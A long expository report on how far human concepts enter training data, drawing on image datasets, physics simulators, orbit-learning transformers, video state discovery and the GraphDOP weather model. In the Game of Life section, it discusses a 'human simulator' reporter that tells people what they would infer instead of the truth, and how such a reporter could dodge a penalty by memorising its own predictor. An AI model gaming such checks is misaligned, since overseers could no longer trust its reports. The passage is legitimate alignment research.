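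Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the pictures by their DINOv2 representations without using the collections' names. The best match between three groups and the three collections was only 47%. They concluded that the differences in content are small, but this method would miss some real differences. The three groups will follow the largest divisions among the pictures, perhaps people, products and landscapes, and every collection has some of each. Captions are a better guide to content because they can't contain resizing marks, though picture quality may affect what a captioning model writes. The score of 64% to 66% from captions suggests that selection leaves a moderate trace in subject matter, much weaker than the headline score of 84.7% would imply.

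Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a model picks up such traces without being trained to look for them. They trained an image generator on each collection without captions, then trained a classifier to tell which generator made each picture. The classifier was correct 77.6% of the time. The generators had reproduced features that distinguished their training sets, though some of these may again have been resizing marks.

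The game can't detect what all the collections share. If people everywhere photograph faces more often than the backs of heads, faces will be equally common in all three collections and won't help a classifier tell which one an image came from.

### A collection without people

One of those shared features is the presence of people. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a collection without people, to address privacy and copyright concerns, but it also helps to distinguish the presence of people in pictures from the choices people make about them. From the 100 million items in YFCC, they kept 17 million pictures with a permissive licence. Removing corrupted and single-colour files left 10 million, and filtering with face and body detectors left 6 million. To limit the influence of prolific photographers, they took at most 80 pictures from each. Paid annotators then spent three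 weeks looking for remaining people, body parts, names and number plates, and flagged about 2% of the pictures. The final collection has about 1.4 million pictures.

Filtering out people left almost all the human choices behind these pictures in place. Somebody still stood at each spot and pointed the camera, and the locations are concentrated in the United States, Europe and Japan. The filter also applied the concept "person" to every picture. By the three-part test, removing people varies with the concept and leaves an obvious trace, but it doesn't make "person" more useful for prediction, because the answer is always "no person" and stating it adds no information. A filter can therefore depend entirely on a human concept and still give a model less reason to learn it.

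Asano and colleagues compared models trained on PASS and on ImageNet by the same self-supervised method. With both models frozen, the PASS model scored eight points lower on recognising ImageNet's own categories (59.5% against 67.5%), four lower on ObjectNet (11.7% against 16.0%) and more than ten lower on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures whose categories all occur in ImageNet. It scored higher on places (52.8% against 50.1%) and dried plant specimens (46.5% against 42.3%). After further training on labelled pictures of people, the two models were equally good at detecting people and within 0.1 points of each other at estimating body poses. Both models saw people during that further training, so these results don't show that a model could learn what a person is from pictures without people.

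Leaving out people doesn't explain most of the losses either. When Asano and colleagues skipped the filter, people appeared in 57% of the pictures, but the ImageNet score rose only from 59.5% to 59.7%. The score rose to 62.4% when they kept the filter and chose pictures to imitate ImageNet's mix of categories, so the choice of categories mattered more for this test than including people did.

### Does selection only change how often things appear?

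One could argue that selection only changes how often things appear, since a filter that keeps more dogs doesn't alter any dog or move the boundary between dogs and foxes. The mathematics partly supports this, because a yes/no rule multiplies the probability of every surviving picture by the same number. If one surviving picture was twice as likely as another before, it still is. The scores from the uncurated Instagram pool also fit this view, since the model recognised everyday objects nearly as well without the later curation.

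But a learner with limited capacity may draw its boundaries according to how common things are. Suppose that a clustering program may form only two groups, and that it measures animals on a scale where huskies are at 0, wolves at 2 and foxes at 5. Putting two kinds in one group costs

cost = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (distance between them)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures of each. With 100 pictures of each animal, grouping huskies with wolves costs 200 and grouping wolves with foxes costs 450, so the program separates the foxes from the rest. Now let a filter remove 90 of the foxes. Grouping wolves with foxes then costs only about 82, and the program separates the huskies instead. The animals are the same, but the program has divided them differently.

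This answer is less convincing for more capable learners. A program that could form three groups would separate all three animals in both cases. The SmartVault's predictor is supposed to be very capable, so it could probably keep any distinction that helps it predict, provided the filter left some examples. Comparing models trained on photographs with models trained on satellite or cell images would test more directly how much the divisions depend on the choice of subject.

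Filtering a collection can create regularities that don't exist in the world, and a more capable predictor is more likely to learn them. Suppose 20% of clips show a face, 20% show fine scenery, and the two are independent. A curator keeps every clip with at least one of them, which is 36% of the total. Among clips without a face, 20% had fine scenery before the selection, and all of them do afterwards. A predictor trained on the selected clips therefore does better if it learns that a missing face means fine scenery.

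## Simulated worlds and the variables chosen for them

Curators select from recordings of a world that already exists, whereas the designer of a simulated world decides what it contains, what properties each thing has and how those properties change. Simulation may therefore look like the clearest case of people putting concepts into data. That doesn't establish whether a model trained on the output recovers those concepts.

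### What a physics simulator keeps track of

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. A user writes a file listing the bodies in a scene, their shapes, masses and colours, and the joints that connect them. The simulator stores these fixed quantities separately from the state, which holds the quantities that change, mainly positions and velocities. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the program computes accelerations from the current state and any control signals, then advances the state by one time step.

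Suppose the scene is a red ball with a radius of 10 centimetres, whose centre starts one metre above a floor. With a time step of 0.005 seconds, the simulation runs as follows:

1. The ball touches nothing, so its only acceleration is gravity, −9.81 metres per second squared.
2. Its velocity changes by −9.81 × 0.005, or about −0.049 metres per second.
3. Its height changes by −0.049 × 0.005, or about a quarter of a millimetre.
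4. The program repeats these steps. After 86 of them the ball reaches the floor, and the contact rules add an upward force.

To make a picture, the program converts the state into a list of geometric shapes, and a renderer draws them from the camera position the author chose.

The most important human concept here is the division into bodies. Authors often name the parts too. For example, MuJoCo.jl's *Package Overview*, a guide to using the simulator from another programming language, looks up a humanoid figure's "torso" by name. Renaming the torso "part 1" would not change the images, but treating it as one rigid piece does, because all its points then move together. Starting positions also affect the images. Gymnasium, a library of practice tasks for learning programs, supplies ready-made hoppers, ants and humanoids, and starts each run from a fixed pose with a little random noise. Its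 humanoids therefore appear in that pose far more often than they would if their limbs were arranged at random.

Anything the author doesn't list is missing from the simulated world as well as from the recording. The ball has no entry for cracks, so it can't shatter however hard it lands, and nothing in the video would lead a predictor trained on it to learn the concept "fragile". Likewise, in a simulated SmartVault, if the author gave the diamond only a shape, a mass and a colour, a copy with the same values would be identical to it, and there would be no hidden fact about the swap for the predictor to report. The author could add an entry marked "genuine", but it would never affect the video unless some rule used it.

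### A world with only cells

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells, each with eight neighbours. Its state consists of which cells are alive and which are dead, and includes no objects. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

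A horizontal row of three live cells becomes vertical in one step and horizontal again in the next. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells just above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come to life.

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Gliders aren't defined in the game's rule, but people watching the grid see a single object moving across it. The concept also makes prediction easier, because shifting a lone glider 100 cells along its diagonal gives the same result as applying the rule 400 times. A concept can therefore be worth learning from a simulation even if the simulation's author never wrote it into the state.

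However, Conway did choose the rule. By the usual account, he tried many and settled on this one because small patterns behaved unpredictably under it, neither dying at once nor obviously growing for ever. A rule of this kind specifies, for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8, whether a dead cell comes to life and whether a live one survives. These 18 yes/no choices allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules, so choosing one supplies at most 18 bits.

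Those few bits affect everything that happens afterwards. Under many other rules, patterns quickly die out or fill the grid with flicker. "Glider" does fairly well on two parts of the three-part test, because Conway's choice made gliders more common than a random rule would have, and so more useful for prediction. It does worse on the other part, because he could select for unpredictable behaviour without having gliders in mind.

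### The diamond problem restated in cells

Christiano and colleagues used the Game of Life in an appendix to restate their problem precisely. Nobody in this imagined world observes single cells. An observation gives the total number of live cells in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and the humans infer objects from differences in these counts. If a glider moves from one such grid into the next, for example, one count falls by 5 and the other rises by 5. The humans explain what they observe with a short list of objects:

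| Type | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks randomly | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
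| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves orthogonally at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

D is the glider and B is the row of three. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for patterns the humans find confusing. Their theory uses many percentages, although the rule that runs the world is deterministic.

The predictor and the humans both work by elimination. The predictor starts with a probability for every history of the cells that obeys the rule. It discards the histories that conflict with the observed counts and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. The humans do the same with histories of objects, giving low initial probabilities to those in which objects behave unusually.

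Now someone asks for the probability that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of the cell histories that contain it there and then:

P(translator) = Σ P(c), over the cell histories c with the pattern in that place

The human simulator works out which counts each cell history would produce, and then what a human would infer from them:

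P(simulator) = Σ P(c) × P_human(a D is there | the counts from c), over all remaining cell histories c

Christiano and colleagues then compared how long a description each reporter needs. The translator has to store every cell of every pattern, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator has to store how the objects behave, and they assumed that this description grows more slowly. For example, "moves orthogonally at speed 2" is the same length for a spaceship of 13 cells as for one of ten million. If the objects are large enough, the translator may therefore be more complicated than the human simulator, as in the SmartVault. The translator may also be slower, since it checks every cell of a pattern while the human simulator works with coarser counts. Favouring fast reporters instead of simple ones might not help, then.

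Another safeguard, penalising reporters that work with too many predictors, fails in this example. The penalty is meant to rule out human simulators, which need only the predicted observations and so work with many predictors, whereas a direct translator depends on the details of one. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and answering nonsense when attached to any other. Memorising is easy when the predictor's whole world, however many cells it has, follows from a rule of a few lines.

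The appendix assumes an ontology mismatch without showing how one would arise. Christiano and colleagues stipulated that the predictor, which receives only counts, has learned about cells. A real model might find gliders easier to learn. They also described the observations as "created by humans for humans". Humans did shape the counts in this broad sense, but the boundaries of the counted areas don't depend on where the gliders are, so the concept "glider" isn't built into the counts.

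### Looking for Newton's force law

Planetary orbits allow a more direct test of whether a model learns the variables behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had a sun and up to ten planets that did not pull on one another. The model received up to 1,000 positions per system, at intervals of a week or six months, and learned to predict the next one. The researchers divided a range of 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun into 7,000 bins and represented each coordinate by the token for its bin.

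One step ahead, the forecasts' squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would not move. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics by training it a little further on new tasks and examining how it generalised. In one test, they created 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the true state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that relied on that state should give similar answers for systems in similar states. This model often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

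In another test, they trained the model to predict the strength of gravity on each planet, then used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. When a simple method predicted the forces from the true state, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

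The data are partly responsible for the failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass cancels out of the planet's own motion, so an orbit around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two correct forces for each test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and again recovered a wrong law. Still, the author of a simulator can include a variable, such as planetary mass, that leaves hardly any trace in the output.

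It's also unclear whether Vafa and colleagues' simulator computed forces. The paper's main text describes a simulation using Newton's laws, while an appendix describes solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any moment. Both methods give the same orbits, but the second needs no forces. If the simulator used the second method, the variable the researchers were looking for explains the orbits but wasn't used to generate them.

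Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such models learn instead by training models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then training them further to reconstruct the board. Many of the reconstructed boards were wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true one. The models had kept the information about the board that they needed to predict the next move and were less reliable about the rest.

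### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones. In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, a circular orbit still looked like four fuzzy clouds after training. Without a good map of space, the model could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

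Liu and colleagues trained new transformers directly on the coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the models learned to recover from their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use and measured how well a linear formula could read different quantities from its activations, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect readout.

| Past positions available | Forces | Shape and size of the ellipse |
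|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation helps to explain the difference. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt the interval between positions and a(t) the acceleration, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model given two positions lacks only the acceleration, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force. A model given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. That method also predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise.

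Liu and colleagues used both sets of variables to generate the data. They drew the size and eccentricity of each ellipse at random, then calculated the planet's path from the force. They also chose how many positions each transformer could use, and that number determined which variables the model represented most precisely. The data did not determine this, because all the transformers learned from the same kind of data.

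Liu and colleagues' reply doesn't fully answer the original finding. Their suns all had the same mass, whereas those in the earlier study ranged from half to five times the mass of ours, and a sun's mass can't be calculated from two positions. A linear readout also shows that a model contains information, but not that it uses that information to generalise to new tasks. To use such a readout, researchers also have to know which quantity to look for.

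IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, summarises a study that used causal tests as well as correlations to examine a transformer trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The study found that the transformer computed the matrix exponential, a standard tool that physicists use for the same problem.

### State variables recovered from video

These transformers received coordinates, so people had already decided that the data would describe the positions of planets. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues started instead from videos, some filmed with a camera and others simulated. They wanted to find out how many numbers describe a moving system, and which ones, without telling the program any physics.

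The method trains a network to compress the current frames into a description and predict later frames from it. It then estimates how many independent numbers these descriptions contain, and a second network compresses them into a list of that length. For a rigid double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, the list had four numbers. Textbooks also use four, an angle and a speed of rotation for each arm. For an elastic double pendulum, whose main arm can stretch, the list had six, which matches the textbook four plus the main arm's length and its rate of change. Both lists were enough to forecast later frames accurately.

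The estimated numbers of state variables needed some human interpretation. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) reports an estimate of 4.71 for the rigid double pendulum and treats it as 4, although the nearest whole number is 5. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports 3.52 for the original method and 4.02 for a newer one. These results are close to the textbook value of 4, but someone who didn't already know that value might have chosen another number.

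The variables themselves matched less well than their number. Chen and colleagues noted that a system's state variables are not unique. Suppose a single pendulum has angle θ and speed of rotation ω, both expressed as plain numbers. A network could store

u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω

and lose nothing, because θ = (u + v)/2 and ω = (u − v)/2. Neither u nor v is a textbook quantity, though the translation is short. A network could equally store some tangled function of the two for which the translation is long.

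Later work suggests that the original variables were rather disorganized. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* compared them with the variables from a newer method. The original variables jumped abruptly within a single video, while the new ones changed smoothly, and one of the new ones rose as the pendulum's angle fell. Even the new variables don't directly correspond to standard human quantities, according to that paper. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise found the learned states "highly disorganized" unless training included constraints that favoured smoothness. The videos showed the same kinds of system, so the closer resemblance to human variables came from how researchers designed the learner.

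### Whether the author's ontology reaches the model

Two programmers could simulate the same double pendulum with different variables. One stores the angle and rotation speed of each arm, four numbers in all. The other stores the horizontal and vertical position and velocity of each arm's end, eight numbers in all, with rules that keep the arms at a fixed length. Apart from rounding errors, the two programs can produce identical videos. A model trained on either program's videos would receive the same data, so the programmer's choice between angles and coordinates could not affect what the model learns.

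The objects and variables an author chooses when writing a simulator can therefore affect a model only through differences in the simulator's output. In this example, both programs rule out bending arms and a third arm, and a good predictor of the video has to respect those limits in some form. Whether it also represents an "arm" depends on whether doing so makes forecasting efficient, and the orbit experiments suggest that the answer can change with the learner's design.

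A model trained on a simulator's state instead of its video receives the variables that the simulator's author chose. If one of those variables is an angle, the model has it from the start, even if it then computes with something else. When a model learns from simulated video, the author has much more influence over what can happen on the screen than over how the model represents it.

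## Candidates for a dataset free of human concepts

A dataset free of human concepts would have to be raw in more ways than lacking labels. People can leave the data's content to chance, to an animal, or to an instrument that records whatever reaches it, instead of deciding it themselves as someone writing a simulator does.

### Pictures made from noise

Pictures in which every pixel is an independent random number come closest to a dataset free of human concepts. No concept would help predict one pixel from the others, so nobody can have put a useful concept in them. But a predictor trained on such pictures would learn only the average brightness and how much it varies.

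In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks on randomly generated pictures instead of photographs, to find which kinds worked best. The networks learned to match crops of the same picture. One program made "dead leaves" pictures, in which shapes of random size, position and colour are layered so that later ones partly cover earlier ones. Another fed random numbers through an untrained image generator. The best of the resulting networks were much more useful for recognising ImageNet's categories than an untrained network, though well short of networks trained on photographs.

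The pictures are free of the concept "dog", since the programs would have drawn the same shapes if dogs had never existed. But they still contain the concept "opaque thing with an edge". Dead leaves pictures imitate how objects in the world hide one another, and a predictor of these pictures does better if it can find the edges.

Human categories also influenced the data indirectly, because Baradad and colleagues judged their programs by recognition tests with human-made labels. Someone who used such tests to pick the best of 16 programs would add at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information from those labels. That is too little to describe a dog, but the choice can still favour a program whose shapes resemble objects.

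### Cameras on animals

An animal can take the photographer's place. Betsch, Einhäuser and colleagues (2004) fixed small cameras to cats' heads and let the cats explore outdoors for *The world from a cat's perspective*. Contrast was no higher in the middle of the images than elsewhere, which suggested to the researchers that cats choose where to look differently from people. Such footage may therefore lack some of the centring found in photographs, although people still chose the cats, the places and the times.

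When an animal wears the camera, its interests replace those of the photographer. For *Who Let the Dogs Out?* (2018), Ehsani, Bagherinezhad and colleagues put a camera on a dog's head and motion sensors on its body, then trained a network to predict the dog's movements from the video. This training also helped the network mark walkable surfaces in other pictures. A dog chooses its path according to where it can walk, so its choices can introduce the concept "walkable surface" into the footage, much as a photographer's choices introduce "dog". People also have that concept, along with "food", "danger" and others that matter to many animals.

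A pet also watches its owner and goes where the owner leads, so its footage still depends on what people do. A camera on a wild seal would avoid most of that influence, but researchers usually have to catch the seal and recover the camera, which limits the animals and places they can record.

### Collisions recorded without selection

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross inside the detectors up to 40 million times a second, far too often to store every result. A system called a trigger keeps a small fraction, mostly crossings that produced something physicists consider interesting, such as a high-energy electron. Physicists also record zero-bias data, a sample of crossings taken regardless of what happened in them, to study the background and check the trigger.

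Zero-bias data contain no everyday objects, but they do reflect the categories of particle physics, because engineers built the detectors in layers that respond to different kinds of particle. For instance, engineers put the outermost layers behind dense material because muons can cross it and most other particles can't.

The form in which a model receives the data also matters. CMS, one of the collider's experiments, has trained two networks on zero-bias data (unselected crossings) to learn what ordinary crossings are like, so that the trigger can keep unusual ones. One network receives a list of candidate electrons, muons and jets (narrow sprays of particles), so software has already sorted the signals into human categories. The other receives a coarse map of where particles deposited energy, which contains far fewer of the physicists' categories.

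### A weather forecaster trained on observations

GraphDOP, a weather forecasting network built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is the closest working example of the predictor in the thought experiment. It learns to predict future measurements from past ones, without training on a reanalysis. Most other global forecasting networks learn from reanalyses such as ERA5, which combine past observations with forecasts from a physics-based model. ECMWF explains that physics-based systems need this step to get the variables they use, because satellites mostly don't measure temperature, humidity or wind directly.

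*GraphDOP* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, describes how it makes a forecast:

1. An encoder takes in 12 hours of observations and links each to the nearest point on an internal mesh. The mesh has 40,320 points, about 111 kilometres apart.
2. At each point, the network stores 1,024 numbers, or about 41 million in total. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning.
3. Another part of the network moves this internal state forward through the next 12 hours.
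4. A decoder predicts what a given instrument will record at a given place and time, using the three nearest mesh points.
5. To forecast further ahead, the system feeds its predictions back in as if they were observations.

For step 4, the decoder needs information about how the instrument will observe the Earth. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) lists the time and position, the altitude or pressure, the height of the sun and the instrument's viewing angle, where these apply. This information matters even when nobody has chosen the subject of a picture, because a satellite's reading depends on its viewing angle whatever lies below.

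Training minimises the average of

w × (recorded value − predicted value)²

where the developers set the weight w by hand for each satellite channel and type of measurement. Many satellite channels respond mainly to the stratosphere, and the developers suggest giving more weight to channels that respond to temperatures lower down. The recordings would stay the same, but the network would have more reason to learn about the layer of air where most weather happens.

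The original system trained on measurements from 2004 to 2021, including satellite readings and reports from weather stations and balloons. By April 2025, ECMWF had about 81 billion reports to train on. The developers looked for measurements that capture the large-scale distribution of heat and moisture, have a physical meaning and don't depend on a reanalysis. They mostly used satellite data that engineers had calibrated but not converted into estimates of the weather. They left out winds inferred from the motion of features such as clouds, because those estimates usually rely on a physics-based model to work out the height of those features. They included cloudy scenes, which conventional systems have often rejected.

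Quality control reintroduced some dependence on physics. The developers compared certain measurements from the ground and the air with ERA5 and removed gross outliers. This check could remove a faulty station's reading of −40 degrees in a warm place, for instance, but it could also remove a correct reading where ERA5's physics-based model was badly wrong. Schindler thought theory could affect a dataset's contents in this way. The check was conservative, and the developers expected to remove its dependence on ERA5 in a later version.

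During training, the researchers also dropped a random quarter of the satellite observations and half of the others in each time window. This step doesn't depend on the weather, so it introduces no weather concept, but it does remove a larger share of weather station reports than of satellite readings.

GraphDOP's forecasts show that it learned a great deal. One day ahead, its errors for air temperature two metres above the ground were 15% smaller worldwide than those of ECMWF's physics-based system. The comparison favoured GraphDOP because its input extended about five hours later and the physics forecasts lacked a standard correction for conditions at individual stations, which can reduce errors by 10% to 15%. Three to five days ahead, GraphDOP was better in the tropics and worse in the northern hemisphere. For most of the variables tested, its forecasts were more accurate than long-term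 averages for up to five days, but the paper describes its skill at this range as "not yet close" to that of the best physics-based systems.

Later versions advance the internal state in several shorter steps, which ECMWF says has made the forecasts sharper and more accurate. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on another weather model, cites a successor, AIFS-DOP, which its developers also describe as forecasting from observations alone. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that end-to-end systems trained on observations still performed significantly worse than operational forecasting. The paper's own system, ObsCast, learned only from observations and was competitive, but it covers a single region.

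GraphDOP also had to learn how to combine the measurements. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Nature*, report that it formed one internal representation of the Earth, shared by different types of observation, and learned the characteristics of the observing systems. Conventional forecasting uses separate models for air, ocean, land and ice, then connects them. According to *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025), GraphDOP doesn't depend on such models, so its developers did not impose that division on it.

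The measurements themselves reflect other human choices. Weather stations record wind as a separate quantity because people built anemometers to measure it, and most stations are where people live. ECMWF has also shown GraphDOP predicting cloud fraction, the share of the sky that stations report as cloudy. Observers traditionally estimated this by eye, in eighths, so those reports depend on human perception.

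GraphDOP's forecast of Hurricane Ian illustrates how a more specific concept might enter the data. The forecast moved the storm too slowly, but it placed a calm spot in the middle of the strong winds, where the eye should be. The developers supposed that the network had learned about eyes partly from dropsondes, instruments that aircraft release into storms. Crews had probably dropped many of them in and around the eyes of earlier hurricanes. If so, "eye of a hurricane" does well on the three-part test, because crews aimed for the eye, readings there are more common than they would be by chance, and knowing where the eye is helps to predict them. But satellites also record eyes without anyone aiming at them, so the network might have learned the concept without the aircraft data.

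### Random places and Bertrand's chords

People choose where to put weather stations, but the locations for pictures of ordinary places could be picked at random. Adams, Elder and colleagues took a similar approach for the Southampton-York Natural Scenes dataset, described in 2016. They surveyed scenes at random locations and recorded the view in every direction, so nobody had to choose where to point the camera. The scenes still had a great deal of order. Surfaces below the horizon were mostly ground, vertical surfaces such as walls and trees were common near it, and ceilings and leaves were common above it.

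But the locations were random only within 25 indoor and outdoor categories, because the researchers wanted to represent the variety of surroundings people encounter. Categories such as "farmland" determined how many scenes of each kind the dataset would include. Even without the categories, the researchers would have had to choose among several meanings of "random".

Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, published a simple example in 1889. Draw a circle with a radius of 1 and an equilateral triangle inside it, with its corners on the circle. If someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? A chord is longer exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre. The answer depends on what chance decides:

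- If it picks the two endpoints on the circle, put the triangle's corner at one of them. The other must fall on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- If it picks a direction and then the chord's distance from the centre, half of the possible distances are short enough. The probability is 1/2.
- If it picks the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle, the midpoint must lie in a disc with half the radius and a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

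Placing cameras at random also requires choosing how to distribute them. Imagine a district whose only town covers 5% of its land and contains 30% of its road length and 80% of its people. Of 1,000 cameras placed at random, about 50 will be in the town if they are distributed by area, 300 if by road length, and 800 if by population. None of these rules mentions houses, but distributing cameras by population would produce a dataset with far more houses than distributing them by area. Particle physicists face a similar choice, because sampling beam crossings evenly over time gives a different mixture from sampling them in proportion to how intensely the beams are colliding.

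The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied to Bertrand in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that the question has one right answer. He imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's exact size or position, so he argued that the answer should stay the same if somebody slightly moves or enlarges the circle.

Only one of the three rules meets this condition. Suppose the straws follow the endpoint rule, and draw a second circle with the same centre but half the radius. The probability is 1/3 for the large circle, but for the small one it is

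arcsin(1/4) / arcsin(1/2) ≈ 0.48

The midpoint rule still works after that change, but it fails if the second circle is small and off to one side, because the probability is then close to 1/2 instead of 1/4. The distance rule gives 1/2 in every case. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle, and the results from 128 of them closely fitted his prediction.

Symmetry can also settle some questions about where to place cameras. If someone spreads cameras evenly across latitude and longitude, a third of them will lie within 30 degrees of a pole, although only 13% of the Earth's surface does. Spreading them evenly by area removes this distortion, and the result doesn't depend on which points are chosen as the poles.

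Symmetry doesn't fully determine a camera's height above the ground, however. A rule that treats all scales alike would put as many cameras between 1 and 10 metres as between 10 and 100, but the scales never run out, so someone has to set limits. Limits of a millimetre and 100 kilometres give eight such tenfold ranges, so an eighth of the cameras would be between 1 and 10 metres up. With limits of a micrometre and 1,000 kilometres, it would be a twelfth. In 2015, Alon Drory raised a more general objection to Jaynes, arguing that the same symmetries can yield any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on the procedure that selects the chords.

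Bertrand's problem also affects this report's three-part test, which compares a real recording with one in which the choice was left to chance. Suppose photographers in the imaginary district take 500 of 1,000 pictures in the town. Their pictures show more houses than chance would produce if the comparison spreads cameras by area, but fewer if it spreads them by population. The test has a definite answer only after someone specifies the chance procedure. This hardly matters for the SmartVault's camera, because cameras scattered by any of the three rules would almost never film a diamond.

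Choosing among the three rules adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to the whole dataset. Spreading cameras by area places them independently of where the houses are, unlike spreading them by population. So random sampling can keep a particular concept out of the choice of location, even though somebody had to choose the sampling rule.

### Photographs, satellite images and cells

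If human choices determine what a model learns, models trained on very different kinds of picture should develop different representations. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues tested this with three versions of DINOv3. Each had about 300 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps on 10 million pictures. The first trained on photographs that DINOv3's developers had curated from Instagram and other sources, the second on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells.

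Raugel and colleagues compared the models with recordings of human brain activity. Eight people had looked at photographs of natural scenes in a scanner that shows where the brain is active, and four had looked at pictures of 1,800 kinds of object while sensors recorded when the brain responded. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, then measured how well its predictions correlated with the brain's response to other pictures. They also checked whether the model's early and late layers matched early and late stages of processing in the brain.

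All three models became more similar to the brain on every measure during training, and the photograph model ended up the most similar. Raugel and colleagues took the shared improvement as a sign that all three kinds of image share some visual features. The satellite and cell models matched the brain partly in areas that handle early vision, where simple patterns may be enough. However, all three models had the same design and training method, which could also explain some of their similarities.

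The photograph model's lead is harder to interpret because the test pictures were also photographs. The satellite model might have scored lower because the test pictures were unlike its training images, even if it represented roads and rivers much as people do. Recording people's brains while they look at satellite and cell images would help to show whether this is the reason. The correlations are also small. For the largest DINOv3 model, trained on photographs, the average correlation across the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after.

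Both alternatives to photographs involved human choices. The satellite images came at random from a company's archive and had only red, green and blue values, without the extra bands Landsat's planners chose for crops and ores. In the microscope images, separate colour channels show structures such as the nucleus and the mitochondria, because biologists add dyes or other markers that attach to them. A channel for the nucleus therefore represents a human category more directly than a photograph represents the category "dog". A model that predicts one channel from the others has to learn where nuclei are.

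Siméoni and colleagues ran the opposite test, giving satellite tasks to a model trained on photographs. They compared it with an equally large DINOv3 model trained on 493 million satellite images, keeping both frozen. Higher scores are better in every row of the table except the last.

| Task | Trained on photographs | Trained on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (average of six tasks) | 81.6 | 81.1 |
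| Outlining areas and objects (average of six tasks) | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| Mapping land cover | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Outlining objects in detailed images | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Detecting objects | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Error in estimating tree height in France (metres) | 2.17 | 2.02 |

The average scores are nearly equal, although the photograph model had trained for much longer and on more than three times as many pictures. The photograph model did clearly better on tasks involving objects, and the satellite model did better on tree height. Both models could therefore support human categories such as solar panels and cattle. But people chose those categories and supplied the labels for the final step, so the scores are little evidence of other ways the two models might divide up a landscape.

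Transfer also has limits. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took DINOv3 models trained on photographs and tested them on medical and biological images. Frozen models matched or beat some specialised medical models on chest X-rays and CT scans, but did badly at tracing the boundaries of tightly packed neurons in electron microscope images.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each tracing disagreed with one made by experts. On the three parts of one dataset, the largest model they tested scored 1.78, 3.27 and 4.39, while the best specialised methods scored 0.57, 0.68 and 1.06. The largest model's errors were therefore roughly three to five times as great, and the paper's description of them as an order of magnitude worse fits only the smallest model. The specialised methods were built for this job, whereas DINOv3 handled each slice separately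 and could not adjust its representations. Liu and colleagues suggested that a model trained on photographs of objects does not capture the fine texture needed to follow a neuron's edge.

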